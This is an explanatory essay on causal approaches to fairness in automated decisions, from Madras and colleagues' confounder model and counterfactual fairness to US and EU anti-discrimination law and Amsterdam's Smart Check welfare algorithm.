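In their 2019 work on causal models, Madras and colleagues dealt with records that have a hidden confounder and may also reflect prejudice. In their graph, the protected attribute A and the confounder U each have arrows to the features X, the treatment T and the outcome Y, and T has an arrow to Y. The probability of a whole record then splits into five factors:

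P(U, A, X, T, Y) = p(U) p(A) p(X | U, A) p(T | U, A) p(Y | U, A, T)

The factor p(T | U, A) describes how past decision-makers behaved, including any prejudice. The factor p(Y | U, A, T) describes what happens to people with or without treatment. Because the two factors are separate, the model can represent doctors' neglect of a group without representing the treatment as less effective for that group.

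The features have no arrows to T or Y in this graph. They serve only as noisy signs of the confounder U, as a nurse's note might be a sign of severity. Causal researchers call such features proxies, which here means proxies for U, not for A. The model also assumes that U is independent of A. If wealth is a confounder and differs between groups, U stands for the part of wealth unrelated to group membership.

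Since nobody observes U, an inference network estimates it from the file. Its answer is a bell curve of plausible values:

q(U | X, A) = Normal(μ(X, A), σ²(X, A))

Training adjusts all the networks together to maximise the sum, over all records, of

E_q[log p(x | u, a) + log p(t | u, a) + log p(y | u, a, t) + log p(u) − log q(u | x, a)].

The first three terms reward values of U from which the model can reconstruct the features, the past decision and the outcome. The last two keep the bell curves close to a standard one, much as in the variational fair autoencoder. The network for Y has a separate branch for each combination of A and T, so the effect of a treatment can differ between groups.

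The trained model estimates three effects for each person:

- the treatment's effect on the outcome, E[Y | do(T = 1), X, A] − E[Y | do(T = 0), X, A];
- the group's effect on the treatment, E[T | do(A = 1), X] − E[T | do(A = 0), X];
- the group's effect on the outcome, E[Y | do(A = 1), X] − E[Y | do(A = 0), X], where the treatment changes as it would have done.

In the earlier hospital example, doctors gave a drug to 80% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. The drug raises the recovery rate by 30 points, and being in group 1 rather than group 0 lowers the chance of getting it by 50 points. Multiplying these two effects (+30 points and −50 points) gives −15 points, the whole gap between the groups' recovery rates.

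To turn the model into a policy, the hospital gives each patient whichever treatment has the better predicted outcome:

π(x, a) = the t that maximises E[Y | do(T = t), X = x, A = a].

In this hospital, everyone in both groups would get the drug. A model trained to imitate the doctors would keep withholding it from most of group 1.

### Results from the infant-health test

Real records never show what would have happened under the other treatment, so Madras and colleagues simulated the decisions and outcomes. They based the simulation on the Infant Health and Development Program, an American experiment that gave some premature, low-weight babies intensive childcare and home visits. The protected attribute was whether the mother was white, and the hidden confounder was the baby's birth weight. At an average birth weight, the simulated programme accepted 70% of one group and 40% of the other.

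They ran each method 500 times. Regret measures how far a policy's average outcome fell short of the best possible one. The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups in the share of children who got the better option. To make the task harder, they removed head size, the feature most closely related to birth weight, and then also removed the number of weeks the baby was premature.

| | Plain network | Causal model with A as an ordinary feature | Causal model with A as a confounder |
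|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, no features removed | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Regret, one removed | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Regret, two removed | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy gap, no features removed | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Accuracy gap, one removed | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Accuracy gap, two removed | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.047 |

Most of the improvement came from modelling the hidden confounder, which accounted for 0.16 of the 0.18 reduction in regret when no features were removed. Giving A its special role reduced regret by a further 0.02 to 0.04 and the accuracy gap by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Some of these differences may be chance, because the standard errors were about 0.01 to 0.02 for regret and 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points for the gap. With two features removed, the ordinary causal model did no better on regret than a non-causal method that trained a separate network for each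 combination of group and treatment.

Giving A a special role helped more with measuring bias. It cut the typical error in the group's estimated effect on the outcome from 3.04 to 2.78, while the typical error in the treatment's estimated effect stayed at 3.8.

The simulation may have understated the benefit for policies. Group membership had the same direct effect on the outcome with and without treatment, so that effect never changed which option was better for a child. The recorded features also affected the outcome directly, which the model's graph does not allow. The method therefore did reasonably well when its assumptions were partly false, but this test is not evidence that it finds the right answer when they are true.

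### When the files say too little about the confounder

Madras and colleagues proved that if the model recovers the full joint distribution of U, A, X, T and Y, all three effects follow from it. For the treatment,

P(Y | do(T = 1), X, A) = ∫ P(Y | T = 1, X, A, U) P(U | X, A) dU.

This condition is hard to meet because U is not in the records. The archive must contain at least some information about every confounder. Without it, the hospital's recovery rates of 58% and 62% are equally consistent with a drug that raises recovery by 20 points and goes mostly to severe cases and a drug that lowers recovery by 4 points and goes to patients at random.

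Even a good sign can mislead an analyst who ignores its errors. Suppose nurses note severity correctly for 80% of patients of each kind. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same note gives an estimated drug effect of 2.4 points, when the true effect is 20. The analyst has to allow for errors in the notes, so the model infers U from the features. With two notes whose errors are independent, exact formulas recover the true effect in some simple cases.

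A causal model that uses neural networks may fail to separate prejudice from the effect of a treatment. In *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation with Deep Latent Variable Models*, Rissanen and Marttinen (2021) tested whether estimates from the causal effect variational autoencoder, the 2017 method that Madras and colleagues extended, approach the truth as the amount of data grows. The estimates did approach the truth when every variable followed a bell curve and the relationships were linear. When the confounder was a yes-or-no variable, like severity in the hospital, they came fairly close but did not converge on the right answer, however many records there were.

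Overlapping features caused a second failure. Rissanen and Marttinen added near-copies of two features, which raised the reward for reconstructing them. The model's U became little more than a copy of the features, so the model in effect compared people with the same features. This is the mistake that gives 2.4 points in the hospital. Halving the weight on reconstruction fixed the problem, but reducing it further made the estimates wrong again. In a version of the infant-health data with one real feature hidden, no weight worked consistently. Even if one had, an institution with real records would not know which weight to choose, because it does not know the true effect to check against.

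Rissanen and Marttinen did not test the version with a protected attribute, and they caution that most of their evidence is experimental. But that version also assumes a normally distributed confounder and is trained to reconstruct the data, so it probably has the same weaknesses. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting more features when confounders might be missing. That should help only if the new features add information about U, since features that repeat existing ones could make the estimates worse.

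### Would the decision have been different for another group?

The same machinery gives a definition of fairness for individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group a, and for every decision y and other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ_{A←a′} is the decision the person would have received if their group had been a′. Working it out takes three steps:

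1. Use the person's record to infer their background variables U.
2. Set A to the other value.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on A, including the features, and then the decision.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that notices red cars have more accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red is X = U + A, where U is aggression, A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and accidents depend only on U. A member of the group with X = 3 has U = 2, and would have had X = 2 outside the group. If the insurer leaves out A and prices on X alone, this driver pays extra because of race. If it also uses A, it can calculate U = X − A = 2 and charge the same in both cases.

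The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only information that A does not affect. The definition can rule out even a perfect predictor of the recorded outcome. If prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of a group, more members of that group really will default on loans. A perfect predictor of default satisfies equalized odds, but it violates counterfactual fairness because the people who defaulted after being refused jobs would have repaid if they had belonged to the other group.

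Kusner and colleagues applied the definition to predicting law students' first-year grades. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) describes one way to meet it, which is to assume exact equations for how race and sex affect grades and test scores, and then predict from the part of each student's results that the equations don't explain. That part is only as accurate as the equations, and a similar subtraction let TabPFN infer people's sex. The 2024 paper also proposes a different kind of counterfactual test and finds that the choice of test can change which model looks fair.

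Counterfactual fairness counts every influence of A as unfair, which many people would find too strict. In the standard example, Berkeley's graduate programs in the 1970s accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but the gap vanished within departments (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). Women had applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant.

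Two invented departments reproduce Berkeley's admission rates of 44% for men and 35% for women. One accepts 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, whatever their sex, and 60% of men but only 37.5% of women apply to the easier one. Changing an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed doesn't change the chance of admission, so sex has no direct effect. If the choice of department can change too, switching from female to male raises the chance of admission by 9 percentage points. Path-specific fairness lets a designer declare some routes through the causal graph acceptable and requires the effect along the others to be zero. Berkeley's admissions would pass if department choice counts as an acceptable route and fail if it doesn't.

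The method keeps only the effects that travel along "paths deemed 'fair'", as a Phenomenal World (2019) essay puts it, but the graph cannot show which paths are fair. The method also assumes that the graph is correct, as *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) points out. Madras and colleagues note that their model could enforce either definition, for example by choosing everyone's treatment as if they all had the same value of the sensitive attribute A, but they did not try it.

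### Correcting the terms of past loans

Real-world treatments are rarely a simple yes or no. A bank that approves a loan also sets its size, length and interest rate, which can affect whether the borrower repays. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) criticize most fairness studies for treating these terms as features of the applicant, even though the bank chose them.

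Majumdar and colleagues use a causal graph that separates prejudice from the effect of treatment. The protected attribute can affect the loan terms directly, or indirectly through features such as salary, and the terms then affect repayment. Total treatment disparity is the difference between the terms a person received and those they would have received in the other group. Direct treatment disparity is the same difference with the person's features held fixed. To calculate both, the researchers train an invertible network that converts each record into background values and back, which lets them follow the same three steps as for counterfactual fairness.

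Women who applied for mortgages in New York in 2017 would have received about $29,000 more if lenders had treated them as men. Only about $6,700 of this difference came directly from gender, and the rest came through other features that differed between men and women.

Unequal loan terms can harm the group that received more. In the German Credit data, men received larger and longer loans than they would have as women, and some of them apparently couldn't afford the payments. Majumdar and colleagues therefore corrected the men's records and left the women's unchanged. For each man, they replaced the loan terms with those he would have received as a woman, and replaced the recorded outcome with the one the model predicts under the new terms. A man who defaulted on a large loan might be recorded in the new data as having repaid a smaller one. A bank can then use the rewritten data to train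 its models for setting terms and predicting repayment.

| Predicted result of giving men women's terms | German Credit | Home Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulting men who would have repaid | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Repaying men who would have defaulted | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Change in the bank's loss given default | −19% | −1% |
| Change in men's expected interest | −21% | −7% |

Banks can also correct a risk score without rewriting anything. Instead of predicting default under the terms a person happened to get, they average the prediction over a fair spread of terms, π:

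R(x, a) = E_{t∼π}[P(Y = 0 | do(T = t), X = x, A = a)]

In German Credit, this lowered men's risk scores, because past loans had been making men look less reliable than they were.

Majumdar and colleagues say the new terms would benefit both sides. This is plausible for men who would otherwise have defaulted. But a smaller loan almost automatically reduces both the bank's loss and the borrower's interest, and a borrower who needed the larger sum may not be better off. All the figures are predictions from the model, which assumes no hidden confounders, a stronger assumption than Madras and colleagues make, and does not correct for selective labels. One advantage is that the correction changes only things the bank controls, so the bank could offer the new terms to a small sample of borrowers and see whether they repay.

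### Can race or sex be a cause?

All these counterfactuals involve changing someone's race or sex while keeping something else the same. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same person. Madras and colleagues disagree, and cite researchers who instead study things that can be changed, such as the components of race.

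Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects instead to treating race as a trait a person has, like a blood type, when centuries of slavery, segregation and immigration law made the racial categories what they are. The objection is not a practical one, since an experimenter can change the name on a job application, but a study that switches "race alone" reduces race to its outward signs.

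Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that an intervention on one mechanism leaves the others intact. The Berkeley graph has separate nodes for sex and department choice, so it must be possible to change how women choose departments without changing what sex is. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such patterns partly constitute sex as a social category. In their view, part of being a woman in that society is that people see mathematics as a subject for men.

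They compare sex with attached earlobes. It would be irrational for an admissions officer to reject people for having attached earlobes, but most people would not call it discrimination in the same sense, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. They argue that subtracting the "indirect effects" of sex removes the social facts that make the direct effect wrong. They want researchers to diagram what makes up a category before arguing about which decisions are fair to its members.

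One common reply is that studies should measure the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can vary. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether that effect is the same as discrimination. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer another answer, which accepts that race is socially constructed. They compare race to colour. When a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, the object's being red and its being crimson both caused the peck. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so red and crimson belong in two graphs at different levels of detail, rather than in one graph as separate causes. Similarly, race can be a cause in a coarse graph while names, schools, ancestry and appearance are causes in a finer one.

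This works only if different detailed changes that amount to the same change of race have roughly the same effect. If a name associated with Black applicants led to fewer interviews but a historically Black university on the CV made no difference, an experiment that varied only names would not have measured the effect of race. Critics can test this condition, but it doesn't settle which attributes make up race. Mossé and colleagues accept that this question involves moral judgements as well as evidence.

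The dispute matters less for choosing treatments than for measuring discrimination. Madras and colleagues' policy intervenes only on T and takes each person's recorded group as given, so a hospital could use it without asking what would happen if a patient's race changed. The rewritten loan archive does depend on such a question, because it uses the terms a man would have received as a woman. But a bank that mainly wanted fewer defaults could avoid the question by estimating how loan terms affect repayment and offering each applicant terms they can probably meet.

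## Does the law allow these corrections, and have they worked in use?

Many of the corrections described so far require each person's race, sex or other protected attribute (A). The law may restrict who can collect that information and how they use it, so the stage at which a correction uses it matters.

| Correction | Needs A in training | Needs A for each new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for each group | yes | yes |
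| Fair normalizing flows, with one encoder per group | yes | yes |
| Encoder trained against an adversary | yes | usually not |
| Reweighted records | yes | no |
| Better target, such as illness instead of medical spending | no | no |
| Written criteria (a rubric) | no | no |

Even for the last two, someone needs A to check whether the correction worked.

### Two kinds of discrimination in American law

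Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as when a bank sets a higher cut-off for Black applicants. Disparate impact means using a policy that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, without enough justification. A bank that refuses everyone from certain postcodes may be liable for disparate impact, even if it never considered race.

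A firm that discovers a disparate impact could remove it by using a separate cut-off for each group, but its decisions would then depend on group membership. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex. If the groups in the hiring archive were racial, dividing group 1's scores by 0.8 to correct the raters' error would probably be illegal.

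The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other attributes. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending. As a result, many lenders have no data on the protected attribute A to train with.

The law is less clear about corrections that use A only in training. A lender could argue that its finished model applies one rule to everybody. An opponent could reply that the lender chose that rule because of its effect on a racial group.

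### Looking for a less discriminatory model

A disparate-impact case traditionally has three steps. The challenger shows that a policy harms one group more than others, and the business then shows that the policy serves a legitimate need. The challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another policy that meets the same need with a smaller disparity.

Developers can search for such alternatives by training many versions of a classifier with different features or settings, then measuring each version's accuracy and the gap between groups. They look for a version that is about as accurate as the current model but has a smaller gap. They need A only to measure the gap.

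Biased records can make a good alternative look bad. If the employer that kept the postcode and had 500 interviews to give now considered a model without it, all 1,000 qualified applicants would have the same score, so the employer would choose among them by lottery.

| Average result for 500 interviews | With the postcode | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews in groups 0 and 1 | 400 and 100 | 250 and 250 |
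| Interviewees recorded as qualified | 96% | 90% |
| Interviewees truly qualified | 100% | 100% |

The alternative scores 6 points lower in accuracy against the records, entirely because of the raters' mistakes. The employer could cite this loss in good faith, but a court that used the records to measure business need would be protecting those mistakes.

Who has to search for a less discriminatory alternative also matters, because outsiders rarely have the model or the data. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. The association says that in housing and home lending, the rule makes the business prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and that federal law puts this burden on the challenger (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact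 rule*).

The association also objects that a challenger can use census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. Its central argument is that New Jersey discarded limits, set by the Supreme Court in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), that keep disparate-impact law from turning into racial balancing. As a result, the association says, the surest way for lenders to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero reported them.

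The objection about race-conscious choices is strong against separate cut-offs but weaker against dropping a postcode or choosing a better target, since neither requires the lender to know an applicant's race. The complaint about census figures has some merit, because a lender's applicants may differ from the local population. But applicants are a selected group, and the lender's own past conduct may have affected who applied.

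### What changed in the United States in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes. (NCLC, the National Consumer Law Center, represents plaintiffs in a lawsuit against one of the resulting rules.)

In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own rules on discriminatory effects and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory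 unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

Lenders face the most direct change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule amending Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and the official notice, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), gives 21 July as the date it took effect. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. The law firm summary Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes:

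- The rule effectively ends disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, so that the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate.
- It stops for-profit lenders from using certain protected attributes to define who can join special purpose credit programmes, which direct loans to groups that have lacked access to credit.

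The second and third changes could affect future training data. The old ban on discouragement had stopped lenders from leaving Black communities out of their marketing, and people who never apply leave no records. The limits on special programmes also affect the lottery that would let a bank learn whether refused applicants repay. A bank would face less legal risk if it opened the lottery to everyone it had refused rather than to one group.

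On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to Rouzer's announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

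An agency can rewrite its regulations, but it cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act survives through court precedent. Despite the title, HUD had only proposed the change. For employment, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the same 1991 Act that bans separate cut-offs.

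States also have their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, employment, housing, education and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules for lenders.

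In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, with a less demanding law. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It instead requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. The law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

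A national lender has less federal pressure to look for disparities than it had in 2024, but it still runs a legal risk if it corrects one by using race. In some states it may be liable if it does nothing. The safest corrections, such as relabeling doubtful cases, changing what the model predicts or dropping a proxy for race, apply the same rule to everybody.

### Europe's permission to use sensitive data

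The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems. These include many of the systems used for hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Under Article 10, providers must use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also look for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

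Representation is the easiest of these duties to check but may be the least useful. The hiring archive contains 1,000 applicants from each group and would pass any test of representation. The "free of errors" duty covers the raters' mistakes, but the records alone don't reveal them. Ceccon and colleagues also criticise the rules for not defining how a provider should show that it has done enough to find and correct bias.

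To comply, a provider may need data it would normally be forbidden to use. EU data-protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool can now, in principle, use its customers' ethnic origin to test the tool for bias.

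The data must be strictly necessary for the purpose. The European Commission had proposed plain necessity, but the Council and Parliament raised the standard, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Other conditions could limit the methods available:

- Synthetic, anonymised or other data must be unable to do the job.
- Nobody outside the organisation may receive or access the sensitive data.
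- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.

These conditions suit reweighting and fair encoders, which can discard A after training, but not separate cut-offs, which need A for as long as the system runs. Deletion could also make it harder to test the correction on new applicants later. Article 4a only permits the use of data and doesn't establish that treating people differently by group is lawful under equality law.

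The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare, but the duties themselves come later:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | duties for high-risk AI covered by product-safety law, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

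The first date was originally August 2026. Other high-risk systems on the market before their date are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Published results from corrected systems in live use are rare. In one case, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements, and the gaps between groups narrowed but fewer people saw the advertisements. A welfare model built by the city of Amsterdam is better documented, because the city shared its code and test results with Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, which published their investigation in June 2025.

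The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications on whether they needed investigation, a screening that caseworkers had done by hand. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, though a flag did not mean refusal. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding a real problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

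The city chose a type of model whose workings the staff could inspect. The model used 15 features, none of which recorded gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some could be proxies for these. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

The training labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The training records were also unlike ordinary applications, since more than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare.

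To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the proportion of people in a group who are wrongly flagged. It reasoned that unjustified investigations do harm, so this proportion should be the same for every group.

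By this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Other measures gave different answers:

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
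| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last looks worse for Dutch ones, much as in the dispute over COMPAS.

The city's measure has the practical advantage of requiring outcomes only for the people the model flags, but it lets a group with more true cases have a higher false positive rate. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were labelled "investigation-worthy". If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would satisfy the city's criterion, but the false positive rates would be 0.15/0.53 = 28% for the Dutch applicants and 0.15/0.40 = 37% for the others. The difference shrinks when few people in either group deserve investigation.

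The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, but not by other attributes. Among "investigation-worthy" applicants, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among the remaining applicants. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. The City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

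From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model mostly increased the number of investigations, and it was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the project.

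Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city calculated. When the city reran parts of its analysis, some results did not match its earlier ones exactly, but the conclusions were the same. The same arrangement, in which an organisation runs an outsider's tests and returns only totals, might also suit audits under Article 4a, which keeps sensitive data inside the organisation.

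### Which failures could theory have predicted?

The excess of investigations was the most predictable failure. Suppose half the training records were "investigation-worthy", that 7% of new applications were, and that each kind of application otherwise looked the same as before. The odds behind every score must then shrink by a factor of

(0.07/0.93) / (0.5/0.5) = 0.075.

A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 in the training data. Among new applicants, the odds are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports agree that the cut-off was probably too low and that raising it would have been easy.

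The first model's bias may be an example of the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described. The caseworkers had been less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, so the model did not simply copy them. If they investigated Dutch applicants on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those investigations would have found anything, and a model trained on the results would have learned that Dutch applicants were safer. The gap between 47% and 60% fits this explanation, but it would also fit a real difference between the groups or prejudice in the labels.

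Reweighting for nationality did not protect other groups. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. When base rates differ between groups, such error measures cannot all be equal across the groups unless prediction is perfect, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the case by calling these trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

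Kallus and Zhou, and Lechner and colleagues, had also shown in theory that a correction tuned on one population can fail on another. Their results could not predict that the bias would turn against women and Dutch applicants, and nobody has established why it did. The applicants may have changed since 2022, or the investigators may have judged live cases differently. Chance may also explain part of the result, since three months of applications might contain too few wrongly flagged people in some groups for a precise comparison.

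The pilot's design made these explanations harder to separate. The model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no current caseworker decisions to compare with the model's. If the city had randomly assigned half the applications to each process, it could have seen whether the new bias came from the model or also appeared in the caseworkers' decisions.
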